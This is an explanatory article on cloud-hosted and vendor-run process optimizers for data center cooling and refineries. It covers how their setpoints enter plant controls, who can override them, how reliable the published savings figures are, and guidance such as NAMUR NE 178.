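# Process optimizers run by outside vendors and cloud services: who can see, stop and change them

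## Control layers, setpoints and outside optimizers

A process optimizer is software that chooses operating targets for a physical plant, within limits, to cut costs, save energy or raise yield. Each target, or setpoint, is a value that a controller tries to hold, such as a water temperature. Some plants now take setpoints from an optimizer that another company trains, maintains or runs, often in the cloud. The best-known cases are in data center cooling and oil refining. These arrangements involve at least two parties. The site is the company that operates the plant, including its staff there. The vendor is the outside company that trains, maintains or runs the optimizer.

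A vendor can send a site as little as one number every few minutes, but that number moves real equipment, and the people who look after the equipment did not write the software that produced it.

### From the sensor to the optimizer

The basic unit of plant control is the loop, described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller calculates a correction from the measurement and the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve or motor applies it. Loops can be nested, so that one supplies the setpoint for another. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

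A chilled-water plant is a good example because it has few parts. Cold water leaves the plant, picks up heat in the space that needs cooling and returns warmer, typically by 10 to 20 °F (roughly 6 to 11 °C), according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Chilled Water Systems* (2012). The warm water then enters a chiller, where refrigerant takes up the heat and turns to gas. A compressor pushes the gas to a condenser, where a second loop of water, called condenser water, picks up the heat and carries it to an outdoor cooling tower. Evaporation in the tower passes the heat to the air. In cold weather, some plants can stop the compressors and use outside air to cool the water.

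The supply-temperature setpoint is the target temperature for water leaving the chillers. Colder water takes more compressor work, so a site that can tolerate warmer water saves electricity. The US Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* puts the saving in chiller energy at 20% for data centers that keep hot and cold air apart and can therefore use warmer water and less air flow. That figure combines the effects of warmer water and reduced air flow, so it doesn't show how much the setpoint saves on its own. The setpoint can only be raised so far before the servers get too warm.

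The local control system sits above the individual controllers and runs the on-site equipment as a whole. In a refinery it is usually a distributed control system (DCS), and in a building it is usually a building management system (BMS). It sends setpoints to the controllers in the field and collects their data. Staff watch it on screens and can enter setpoints by hand. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that most chiller plants follow fixed rules for which machines run and at what setpoints. Those rules rarely give the cheapest combination, because the choices interact. Colder condenser water takes more fan power at the towers, but it can lower the total bill by making the chillers more efficient. At one site in the study, running two chillers instead of one used more power at a cooling load of 200 tons (about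 700 kW of heat) but less at 800 tons.

The optimizer is a layer on top of these controls. The one Luo and colleagues tested took about 50 readings every five minutes and generated about 100,000 candidate combinations of setpoints and on/off choices. Neural networks trained on the plant's own data predicted each candidate's energy use and whether it would push a measurement past its limit. The software discarded candidates predicted to break a limit and usually sent the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally it tried a less certain one to learn from the result. The developers themselves, a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, reported energy savings of 9% and 13% at two sites compared with Trane's rule-based control.

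When setpoints from an optimizer take effect without a person approving each one, the optimizer runs in closed loop. (Control engineers also use the phrase for any loop that corrects itself from measurements, which causes some confusion.)

A safety instrumented system is a separate layer, with sensors, logic and valves or switches used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes control, which keeps the plant within its normal operating limits, from protection, which acts at the edge of its safe limits. A trip shuts equipment down once a hazard begins to develop, while an interlock blocks a command from a person or the control system that might start one. HSE wants protection to be independent enough of control that a single fault cannot disable both. However, NIST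 notes that some modern safety systems exchange data with the control system.

Safety instrumented systems are typical of refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants. A chilled-water plant usually relies on simpler cut-outs inside the chillers, and its owner's greatest fear is that the servers will overheat.

An optimizer can do harm even if it cannot touch the safety system. HSE points out that failures of an ordinary control system can make the protective system act more often, which raises the overall chance that protection fails when it is needed. For a control system outside the safety category, HSE accepts no claimed failure rate better than one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of running. Its guidance is about control systems in general, but the same reasoning applies to optimizers, because one that saves energy by holding a plant close to its limits leaves less room for every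 other fault.

### An invented plant

In an invented example, a plant cools one data hall with several chillers, and its supply setpoint is currently 9.0 °C. With the temperature rise that EPA calls typical, the water would return at about 15 to 20 °C. A vendor's optimizer runs on a cloud host's computers and sends the site's BMS a new supply setpoint every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At that rate, nobody will approve each value individually.

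Suppose the hall is lightly loaded one mild afternoon and the optimizer sends a setpoint of 9.5 °C. The BMS passes it to the chillers, whose controllers reduce compressor output. The water warms by half a degree, the plant draws less power, and some minutes later the air in the hall warms a little too. At the next cycle, the optimizer receives new readings and calculates the setpoint again.

Now suppose a technician has taken one chiller out of service for cleaning, and the data sent to the vendor doesn't show it. The optimizer may send the same 9.5 °C setpoint, even though no software has failed and every message has arrived on time. The hall then has less spare cooling than the calculation assumed, and a jump in server load could use it up.

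### Commands, feedback and process models

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands and their causes. It uses a control structure, which is a diagram of who or what controls a process. Commands, which the handbook calls "control actions", run down the diagram, and feedback runs up. Each controller has authority over what is directly below it. A controller can be a device, a program, a person or an organization.

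Every controller acts on a process model, which represents the plant. In a person, this is a mental model. In the optimizer, it is what the neural networks have learned from past data, plus the latest readings. Feedback keeps the model up to date. If feedback is missing, late or wrong, the model no longer matches the plant, and a command that fits the model can be bad for the plant, as in the example of the chiller out for cleaning.

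For the example plant, the diagram would hold roughly the following.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineers | New model versions, changed settings | Logs and performance data | How the optimizer behaves at this site |
| Site's control room staff | Optimizer on or off, limits, manual setpoints | BMS screens, alarms, what they see on their rounds | What is running, what is under repair |
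| Optimizer | Supply setpoint every five minutes | Temperatures, flows, power use | Predicted energy use and temperatures |
| BMS | Setpoints and start/stop signals to equipment | Sensor readings, equipment status | Fixed rules and current readings |
| Chiller controller | Compressor output | Temperature of the water leaving the chiller | Gap between that temperature and the setpoint |

Leveson and Thomas add two cautions about such diagrams. The arrows show the flow of information, not the wiring, so a setpoint that crosses several networks on its way to the BMS still appears as one arrow. An arrow also means only that the designers have provided a way to send the command. The command may never arrive, or the receiver may have good reason to disregard it.

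Drawing the diagram can expose flaws before any further analysis. In the example plant, it shows two groups of people above the optimizer. The control room can switch it off and the vendor's engineers can replace it with a new version, but neither group has authority over the other. Leveson and Thomas warn that when controllers share a process in this way, responsibility can become diffuse and each may make wrong assumptions about what the other is doing. Site staff and the vendor might each assume that the other would notice a bad run of setpoints.

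In the handbook's worked example, the flight crew must disable an aircraft's automatic brake controller if it malfunctions, so the crew needs feedback that shows when it is malfunctioning. Similarly, a site's right to switch off an optimizer does little good if operators can't tell from the control room's screens whether an unusual setpoint is good or wrong.

### When the optimizer belongs to another company

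All of this would apply to an optimizer that the site had written itself. Outside ownership changes who holds the pieces.

A site's own engineer knows the plant and can walk over and look at it, while a vendor's engineer may know it only through data. Luo and colleagues describe how hard it was to pass knowledge from one group to the other. A facility manager could look at a situation and say at once whether something was wrong, but had never needed to express every such judgment mathematically in advance. The teams ended up with 59 limits on the optimizer's commands and 24 on sensor readings. Some combinations of limits left no permissible command, so the developers and the facility manager had to work out together which ones the plant really needed.

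Incentives differ as well. The optimizer in those trials was set only to minimize the chiller plant's energy use, so anything else the building's managers cared about had to be entered as a limit. A vendor whose fee depends on savings also gains from every hour the plant supplies warmer water, while the site bears the loss if servers overheat. A contract can correct for this if the people drafting it anticipate the problem.

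The site and the vendor may also each lack information that the other has. Luo and colleagues report that cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger causes a sudden jump in its efficiency, and that recalibrating a temperature sensor causes a sudden shift in its readings. Both jobs are routine maintenance for the site, but a vendor who hasn't been told about them sees a plant that seems to have suddenly changed. The vendor knows when it last retrained the model and where the model predicts badly, and the site may know neither.

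A plant's procedures for approving changes may not suit an optimizer that changes often, either. Many plants hold a formal review, known as management of change, before they alter equipment, technology or procedures. A review built around work such as replacing a pump was not designed for frequent changes to a model and its software. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, and the software that turned the optimizer's choices into commands for the equipment changed several times during their trials.

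"The vendor" may also be several companies. At least four jobs need doing, and a different party can do each of them:

- The owner holds the rights to the software and the trained model, and decides on what terms anyone may use them.
- The host runs the computers on which the optimizer works.
- The operator runs the optimizer from day to day, which includes turning it on, setting its limits and watching its output. (The control room's operators run the plant, and they may or may not have this job too.)
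- The maintainer retrains the model, repairs the software and installs new versions.

The example plant's optimizer could start sending water temperature setpoints that are too high at three in the morning. In this scenario, the host sees healthy servers, and the maintainer installed a new model at midnight and has gone home. The operator might be a service company that watches forty sites from one room, and the owner has a license agreement. The hall would be getting warmer even if each party had done its job properly.

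CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, address this division in voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, written jointly with agencies from several other countries. They want the owners and operators of critical infrastructure to define roles clearly with the AI manufacturer, the supplier of the control equipment and any integrator or managed service provider, much as customers divide duties with a cloud company. The agencies also write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", but they don't specify which company's staff should be responsible.

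At each plant, someone has to find out how a setpoint computed elsewhere enters the local control system, and what happens in the hall when the connection or the vendor's service fails. They also need to know who sees which data, who can refuse a setpoint or stop the optimizer, and who may change it. When a setpoint does damage, one of these parties will have to take responsibility.

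## Where the optimizer runs and who operates it

The invented plant took its setpoints from a cloud host, but a vendor can also install an optimizer on a computer at the site, or train a model in one place and run it in another. That choice affects which companies are involved and what each has to do.

Four companies or partnerships have published enough about their arrangements to compare. Google and DeepMind, both part of Alphabet, built a cloud optimizer for Google's own data centers. They later tried a related one with Trane on the two chiller plants that Luo and colleagues describe. Imubit sells an optimizer to oil refineries and chemical plants. Phaidra is a Seattle startup led by DeepMind alumni, according to the technology news site GeekWire. It sells cooling control to data centers and has also worked for the drug company Merck.

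| Optimizer | Training | Where it computes setpoints | How often | Fallback | Who does which job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centers, 2018 | On plant data; location unclear | Cloud | Every 5 minutes | On-site rules | Google and DeepMind own and maintain it; data center staff supervise it |
| Trials with Trane (paper of 2022) | Daily, on data from the site; location unclear | Outside the BMS; location unclear | Every 5 minutes | Trane's rule-based control | Google and DeepMind own and maintain it; Trane supplies the BMS and switches the optimizer on |
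| Imubit in refineries | On Imubit's design platform; location unclear | On the premises | Unclear | Unclear, though the DCS stays in place | Imubit owns, installs and maintains it; refinery staff run it day to day |
| Phaidra at Merck, from 2022 | On the plant's past data; location unclear | Cloud | Unclear | Local control | Phaidra owns and maintains it; Merck's operators can take over |
| Phaidra's liquid cooling agents, 2025–26 | In simulation, then on the live system | Unclear | Within 10 seconds of a load change | Unclear | Phaidra owns and trains them; the site's team installs updates |

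"Unclear" means that the companies' public accounts don't give enough information to tell. The companies generally disclose more about where the software runs than about where they train it, even though the training data describes the customer's plant in detail.

### From advice to direct control

In 2016, Google's optimizer recommended settings, and data center staff checked the recommendations and applied them by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the staff learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But applying the recommendations took too much effort, and the staff asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual step. By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centers.

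Every five minutes, the cloud software collects readings from thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to find the actions predicted to use the least energy within its safety limits. It sends these actions to the data center, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The software estimates its own uncertainty and drops any action in which it has low confidence.
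- The cloud software and the local control system both check the chosen action.
- The system monitors continuously for broken safety limits.
- The cloud software and the physical plant stay in constant communication.
- If the optimizer breaks a limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
- The switch is smooth, so that the equipment doesn't get a sudden change.
- Conventional rules stand by as a backup.
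- A human override is always available and supersedes the optimizer.

Half of the list is about the optimizer giving up control, which makes sense because its mistakes can heat up servers. But Gamble and Gao don't say what the neutral state is, what level of confidence is too low, or how long communication with the cloud can be lost before the site carries on without it. They do say that Google deliberately kept the optimizer within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

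Phaidra took a similar route at Merck's largest manufacturing site, in West Point, Pennsylvania. Four linked chiller plants there, with a total capacity of 60,000 tons (about 210 MW of heat), serve the production of vaccines and other medicines. According to Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024), the work began in spring 2021 with a month of recommendations for one of the four plants. Merck's staff reviewed each one and gave Phaidra feedback on any they didn't carry out. Merck then approved direct control, and after nearly a year of development Phaidra had an optimizer, which it calls an agent, ready for each plant in April 2022. In this version, Phaidra's cloud service calculates the setpoints and writes them to the BMS.

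By the end of 2022, the agents were running the plants 84% of the time on average, so they were off for nearly four hours in an average day. Merck's operators can return a plant to local control whenever they need to repair or change equipment. The agents keep receiving data while they are off, so they have some chance of detecting what has changed before they start again.

A person who applies every setpoint by hand may notice a bad one. Removing that person was a simpler decision for Google than for Merck, because one corporate group owned the optimizer, the data centers and the servers. Alphabet would gain from a lower electricity bill, but it would also pay for any overheated servers. Data center staff who didn't trust the optimizer could raise the problem with colleagues, while Merck was dealing with a supplier. Google's experience is decent evidence that a cloud service can control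 a cooling plant, but much weaker evidence of how well a customer's site and an outside vendor will work together.

### How the optimizer chooses

Luo and colleagues give by far the fullest account of how one of these optimizers reaches a decision. The system used 50 measurements, which the team had selected from 176, and the software had to choose 12 values. At one site, these included a water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C) for each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. Each calculation went as follows.

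1. The software generated combinations of the 12 values that obeyed the fixed limits on commands. Even a coarse grid would have held about 10 million combinations without those limits. With them, about 100,000 remained. Most were close to the current settings, with a few bigger moves mixed in.
2. Ten neural networks predicted what each candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. They predicted the plant's average power use and, for each of the 24 limits on sensor readings, the highest or lowest value that the reading would reach. The networks shared one design but began training from different random values. Their average served as the prediction, and their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagreed, served as an estimate of uncertainty.
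3. The software discarded any candidate that came too close to a limit. For an upper limit *u*, with an average prediction *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, a candidate survived only if *μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*.
4. In 95% of cycles, the software chose the surviving candidate with the lowest value of *μ* + *σ* for energy, so uncertainty counted against a candidate.
5. In the remaining 5%, it reversed the sign and favored a low value of *μ* − *σ*, so uncertainty counted in a candidate's favor. It then drew one at random, with better odds for better scores.

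In an invented example, the supply water must not exceed 45 °F. A candidate with a predicted peak of 44.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.3 °F passes, because the sum is 44.9 °F. A candidate with a lower predicted peak of 44.5 °F but a standard deviation of 0.8 °F fails, because the sum is 45.3 °F.

Suppose two candidates remain, A and B. The networks predict 500 kW for A with a standard deviation of 10, and 495 kW for B with a standard deviation of 30. In an ordinary cycle, the software adds the standard deviation to the prediction and chooses the lower score. It chooses A, with 510 against 525, although B has the lower prediction. In an exploratory cycle, it subtracts the standard deviation, which gives 490 for A and 465 for B, so it favors B. B might use much less power than A, and trying it produces data that the networks lack.

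An optimizer that runs all day at this rate explores about 14 times in its 288 cycles. Each time, it experiments on the plant, though only with candidates that have already passed the limit checks.

Much of the system relied on ordinary engineering judgment. The team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Trane's rules had produced about ten times as much training data as the optimizer had, but those rules rarely varied their settings. Networks trained on that data could predict energy use well from the sensor readings while ignoring the setpoints, which would make them useless for comparing setpoints. The team ended up training only on data from periods when the optimizer had been in control.

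To catch this sort of failure, the team wrote a few dozen tests based on expert knowledge and past data. One test changed a chiller's setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change the engineers expected. The tests' combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to put a new model into service. Daily retraining relies heavily on tests like these because it produces a new model to check every day.

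Luo and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, which means that software learns from the results of its own actions which choices bring the most reward, in this case lower energy use. People often describe Google's 2018 controller the same way, but the public record doesn't settle whether they are right. Gamble and Gao never use the term. They describe networks that predict energy use and software that picks the best action, which would fit reinforcement learning or a simpler method. Luo and colleagues write that their core algorithm is "similar" to the one in Google's data centers and that they based their work on it, which is some evidence that Google used reinforcement learning too. For the people who run the plant, the label matters less than whether the controller tried uncertain settings on purpose. The similarity doesn't show that Google's controller did, and Gamble and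 Gao mention only that it rejected such settings.

### What the savings figures measure

Google reported a 12% improvement in the electricity the plant used per unit of cooling when direct control launched, which grew to around 30% over nine months. Both figures are relative to the plant's performance before the optimizer took over. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to more training data, and their graph shows the number of training examples rising from roughly 12 million to over 80 million.

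The comparison is weak. A plant's efficiency changes with the weather, the server load and the condition of the machines, and Gamble and Gao don't explain how they allowed for any of these. The graph runs from September 2017 to July 2018, so the season changed while the data accumulated. One of Google's operators praised the software for learning to exploit winter conditions, a real skill that it could show only in winter. The graph also labels its line as a trailing twelve-month figure, although direct control had been running for only about nine months. The savings may well have been large, but the published data don't show how much came from the optimizer's learning and how much from everything else that changed.

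Luo and colleagues ran a much better test at two sites: a university chiller plant that served several buildings, and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the optimizer and Trane's rule-based control alternated daily. The team left out the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects didn't count toward the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The savings of about 9% and 13% come from this comparison. The optimizer kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as Trane's rules did.

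Some of the paper's caveats make the result look stronger. Trane's rules had been tuned up before the trial, so an average plant might save more. Others cut the opposite way:

- The trials took place in mild months, and the optimizer saved least in hot weather and at high loads, when the machines were near full capacity and left it few choices. A full year in a hot climate could look worse.
- Savings grew during the trial, but the team couldn't tell whether the cause was more data, software repairs along the way or cooler autumn weather.
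- There was no time to test the system's parts separately, so nobody knows how much the neural networks contributed and how much came from the hand-written rules.

Setting up the system also took months of work with Trane and the building managers, and savings of this size may not be worth that much labor at a smaller plant.

The optimizer learned to compensate for an inaccurate sensor. The temperature sensor in a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45 °F delivered water at 43 °F by the main sensor. The optimizer raised the setpoint to 47 °F and got 45 °F, the warmest water that the limits allowed, which saved energy. But if a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water above the limit until the optimizer adjusted.

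Phaidra's best reported result at Merck, a 16.2% cut in one plant's energy use compared with its usual rules, came from a month when people were still applying the recommended setpoints. It therefore does not measure the saving from autonomous control. Once agents controlled all four plants, the results were less impressive, and Phaidra gives no number for them. Phaidra and Merck concluded that the plants needed coordination because they fed one shared loop, and in early 2023 Phaidra added a fifth agent to balance the load among them. That explanation is plausible, but the later results could also have been weaker because the good month at one plant was partly luck.

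All three sets of figures come from companies that built or sold the optimizer. Only the trials with Trane included a proper concurrent comparison.

### Optimizers on the premises

Some commercial optimizers run inside the refinery rather than in the cloud. Imubit says on its product page, *Deep Learning Process control*, that it installs its controller inside the refinery's air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The controller works with the refinery's DCS and with its advanced process control, older software that coordinates many control loops at once. It runs in closed loop and adjusts several process units together as feedstock, product prices and plant limits change.

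Imubit designs the controller on its own platform, where it sets the goal, the limits and the variables the controller may move. Before the controller goes live, the refinery's engineers can replay past periods to see what it would have done. The replay is a useful but limited check, because the plant never made those moves and its response has to be predicted.

The refinery's own staff have more to do than in the cloud cases. Planners supply prices, process engineers supply limits, and control engineers manage the connection to the existing controls. Control room staff can tighten the controller's bounds at any hour.

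Because the software runs on the premises, a failed internet connection can't interrupt the setpoints. The refinery still depends on Imubit, which designs, updates and supports the controller. Imubit says that prices reach the controller in real time and that it supports the software continually, so data and updates must cross the air gap somehow, either through a tightly restricted link or on a device that someone carries in. Imubit doesn't explain how on that page, and a refinery would need to know before relying on the isolation.

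Buildings and data centers also use both cloud and on-premises optimizers, sometimes from the same vendor. Siemens' *Comfort AI* (2026) is a cloud service that calculates indoor temperature setpoints every 15 minutes and sends them to a building without human approval. Siemens' *White Space Cooling Optimization (WSCO)* runs on the premises and controls the air handlers in a data center. Honeywell's Forge Cognition is in a pilot at NVIDIA's Voyager campus. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026) describes it as self-contained, which suggests that it runs on local computers, though vendors use such words loosely.

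### Cooling agents that act within seconds

AI data centers have created demand for a much faster optimizer. In the newest centers, liquid flows through plates on the chips and carries the heat away, according to *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers* by CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI computing. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) controls the liquid's temperature and flow.

When a large AI job starts, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional controller reacts only after the coolant has warmed, which takes three to five minutes, according to Phaidra (2026). Meanwhile, the chips may slow down to avoid heat damage. Operators usually deal with this by keeping the coolant colder than necessary, which wastes energy.

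Phaidra's cooling agent monitors the server racks' power draw, which rises before the coolant warms up. It sends new setpoints to the coolant distribution unit (CDU), and Phaidra says the response takes less than 10 seconds. At that speed, staff can't review individual setpoints, and a bad one could take effect before anyone in the control room notices.

Phaidra and its partners tested the agent on live AI systems, including some of CoreWeave's, and reported that temperature spikes overshot the target 75–80% less than with well-tuned conventional controllers. Phaidra's product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, reports that spikes of 5–6 °C shrink to about 1 °C. Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) reports that spikes of 3–5 °C shrink to less than 0.5 °C across a 100 MW cluster. Its unnamed narrator writes as the cluster's operator and doesn't identify the site.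 The numbers may come from separate tests, but Phaidra doesn't say.

The basic claim is believable, since a faster response to a known early signal ought to help, but all the evidence for how much it helps comes from interested parties. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, co-wrote the white paper on the tests with Phaidra, CoreWeave and the data center company Applied Digital. It is also an investor in Phaidra, according to Phaidra's *News & announcements*. CoreWeave confirms that it uses AI agents to manage liquid cooling, but it doesn't name Phaidra or give any figures. GeekWire's coverage of the announcement restates the company's explanation. Nobody outside the partnership seems to have published a test.

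It is also hard to establish where these agents run. Phaidra's *Next Level IT Security* (2024) describes a cloud service that works alongside the site's local control system, which ignores any command outside its own bounds. That document predates the cooling agents. Phaidra's *Security for mission-critical infrastructure*, which does cover them, says that the site sends data out to Phaidra, Phaidra never opens a connection into the site, and the site's own team reviews and installs updates. These updates imply that at least some software is on the site's computers. But a connection that the site opens can carry replies back, so Phaidra's cloud could still be calculating the setpoints. The 10-second response doesn't show where the calculation happens, because a message can usually reach a cloud computer and return in well under a second.

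Phaidra's statements about training are harder to reconcile. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes an agent that learned first on a detailed simulation of an NVIDIA computing cluster, then for several hours on the live system, where it improved without human help. The product page still advertises a self-learning agent. Yet on its security page, Phaidra promises "No training on customer operational data." Perhaps the promise covers only models that several customers share, or the language models in Phaidra's other products. Customers can't tell from these pages whether the agent cooling their servers will behave the same way next week.

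### Newer deployments and more companies

Some deals announced in 2026 don't involve setpoints. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that Aligned Data Centers is installing Phaidra's Prism across its sites. Prism monitors data from the building and power systems for early signs of trouble and answers questions from staff, but it can't change anything in the plant. Counting Prism customers together with those using the cooling agents would overstate how many sites have handed over control.

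Others are still trials or plans. In February 2026, the UAE's energy ministry, Khazna Data Centers and the company Agility announced a pilot of Phaidra's agents, with Khazna supporting the evaluation at selected data centers. *Ministry of Energy & Infrastructure, Khazna, Agility announce pilot* (WAM, 2026) describes what the partners hope to learn but reports no results. Published results would be a useful test, because Luo and colleagues' optimizer would have had the least room to save energy in a hot climate.

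Two more partnerships involve other companies. *Salute & Phaidra unite to boost AI data centre cooling* (Salmon, 2026) describes a joint offer in which Phaidra supplies the control software and Salute supplies an operations service for liquid cooling. In August 2026, InfraPartners, which builds data centers from factory-made parts, agreed to integrate Phaidra's agents into its designs. A buyer could therefore get the building and its optimizer together, before the people who will run the data center have had any say in the choice. With a service like Salute's, those people may not work for the data center's owner.

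## How an outside setpoint enters the plant

Whoever supplies or runs the optimizer, its setpoints have to get from the vendor's software into the site's control system. In the invented cooling plant, the supply setpoint is 9.0 °C, and the optimizer, running on a cloud host's computers, has just settled on 9.5 °C. The new value then takes this route:

1. The vendor's software puts the number into a message, along with the name of the setpoint, the time and a credential that identifies the sender.
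2. The message crosses the internet to a gateway, a computer at the site that stands between the outside network and the control network.
3. The gateway checks the credential and translates the setpoint's name into the address of a variable in the BMS.
4. A local gate, which is checking software that the site owns, compares the request with the site's own limits and accepts, alters or rejects it.
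5. The BMS passes 9.5 °C to the chillers, which supply slightly warmer water.
6. The water reaches the air handlers, which cool the hall by blowing air over coils of chilled water. Their controllers detect warmer air and open the water valves a little further.

The vendor sends a setpoint rather than valve commands, and a local loop moves the valves just as it would if a technician had typed 9.5 into the BMS. An outside setpoint differs in how it enters the plant and who or what checks it on arrival. Gamble and Gao describe one such check at Google, where the local control system rechecks every action that the cloud software has approved.

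### Which side opens the connection

The vendor's server can open the connection itself. The site then has to leave a way in, such as an open port in its firewall or a standing private link, and the vendor's server logs on and writes a new setpoint whenever it has one. Each setpoint arrives immediately. The vendor's engineers can use the same route to look into problems, but anyone who steals their credentials can use it too. The damage an intruder could do depends on what the login permits, which may be far more than changing one temperature.

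Some malware is written specifically for control systems. *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* (Zhao, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2016 Industroyer attack on Ukraine's power grid and the Triton attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Neither attack went through an optimizer, but every permanent connection into a control network gives such attackers another route to try.

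Alternatively, the site's gateway can open the connection. Every five minutes it contacts the vendor's service, collects any waiting request and disconnects. The firewall can then block all incoming connections, and the site can end the arrangement by switching off its own gateway. The gateway can also discard anything that isn't a number in the expected format. Phaidra promises never to open a connection into a customer's site, which fits this pattern.

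Fetching can delay a setpoint by almost five minutes if the optimizer finishes its calculation just after a fetch. A chilled-water plant can tolerate that delay, but Phaidra's liquid cooling agent, which reacts within 10 seconds, could not. If that agent ran in the cloud, the gateway would have to fetch every few seconds or keep a connection open. Keeping a connection open loses some of the advantage of fetching.

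The two sides can also communicate through a message broker, a server that both connect to. The vendor posts requests there and the gateway collects them, so neither needs a direct link to the other. But if another cloud company runs the broker, the site has one more party to trust.

### The joint guidance on inbound access

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025 with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies' definition expressly includes building management systems, so the advice is as relevant to a cooling plant as to a refinery.

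The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network, or pass it through a broker, without granting "persistent inbound access", so that the AI system does not become a lasting route for attackers into the plant. They also want any new remote connection to go through the protected zone the site already uses for such traffic.

This works well for an AI system that only gives advice. In the agencies' example, software uses data it can read but not change to predict when equipment will need maintenance, and people decide what to do. Readings go out, and nothing has to come back in automatically. A closed-loop optimizer is much harder to fit in, because new setpoints have to come back in every five minutes.

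Whether the two can be reconciled depends on what counts as access. A gateway that fetches its own requests satisfies the advice if access means a network connection opened from outside. If it means a lasting ability to affect the plant, no outside closed-loop optimizer can satisfy the advice, because the customer is paying for that ability. The agencies' reason favors the broader meaning, since an intruder who took over the vendor's cloud service could leave a bad setpoint for the gateway to collect without breaking into the site.

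Fetching is still worth having because the same intruder could send the site only numbers, and couldn't log on, explore the network or reprogram a controller. The site can also check those numbers.

The agencies are wary of closed-loop operation and advise sites to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is changing control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to decide when to bring a person in. A site could treat setpoints similarly, accepting small changes automatically and holding unusual ones for approval, but the agencies don't develop such a scheme.

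They also tell sites to ask whether a vendor can work on the premises or without continuous internet access. Imubit's refinery controller works this way, so its setpoints don't have to come in from outside. The site still needs to check them, because an on-site optimizer can produce setpoints as bad as those from a cloud service.

### NAMUR's Verification of Request

NAMUR recommendation NE 178, *Verification of Request*, sets out how a request from an outside application can reach a plant's controls. NAMUR is an association of companies that use automation in the process industries.

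NE 178 belongs to a larger design, the NAMUR Open Architecture, which leaves the existing control system as it is and adds a second channel beside it for monitoring and optimization. Data leaves the plant through a "diode", which passes information in one direction only, as the cybersecurity agencies prefer. NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI's *MTP and NOA* (2021) presents verification of request as an equally secure path back into the plant that can close optimization cycles.

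Pakala and Diedrich's *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* describes the steps as they stood when NE 178 was still a draft. In their scheme, a piece of software called the request issuer asks for a change, a second, the VoR server, receives the request, and a third, the VAS server (for "virtual automation server"), deals with the plant's controls. The table applies this scheme to the example plant, with the vendor as the issuer.

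| Step | What happens | Software | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The issuer describes the change it wants | Request issuer | Vendor |
| Authentication and authorization | Confirms who the sender is and whether it may make this request | VoR server | Site |
| Verification | Tests the request against true-or-false rules | VoR server | Site, which also writes the rules |
| Mapping | Translates the request into changes to particular variables | VoR or VAS server | Site |
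| Acceptance | Checks that the plant is ready, for example that any staff it needs are present | VAS server | Site |
| Mapping verification | Checks that each change is necessary and possible | VAS server | Site |
| Feedback | Reports the outcome to the issuer | VAS server, then VoR server | Site sends it, vendor receives it |

The site controls every step between the request and the feedback. A vendor can request a change but cannot decide whether it happens. The site may buy the software for these steps or pay an integrator to configure it, but NE 178 makes the plant owner responsible for the verification rules.

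If any change in a request is impossible, the site's software rejects the whole request. It sends no feedback to a sender that fails authentication, to avoid helping an intruder guess what went wrong. It tells other senders the status of their requests but nothing about the plant's internal systems. The software timestamps and stores every request and all feedback so engineers can trace a change afterward.

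Mapping lets an outsider request "stop the water flowing into the tank" without knowing which valve that involves or how to address it. This protects a plant's secrets from a company that knows little about the plant. It gives less protection against an optimizer's vendor, which needs detailed plant data to train the model.

NE 178 conflicts with the joint guidance on human approval. Pakala and Diedrich report that NE 178 calls for plants to automate acceptance and keep people out of that step where they can. The cybersecurity agencies want AI to control less without a person involved. NAMUR's approach is more practical when a setpoint arrives every five minutes, but people then have to exercise their judgment in advance, by writing rules that cover what a person would have noticed at the time.

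The announcement of the finished recommendation on the website of the trade fair Valve World Expo lists the same five processing steps as the table. Zhao and colleagues list one more step, propagation, between mapping and acceptance, and criticize Pakala and Diedrich for leaving it out. Judging by its name, this step probably hands a mapped request to the core control system.

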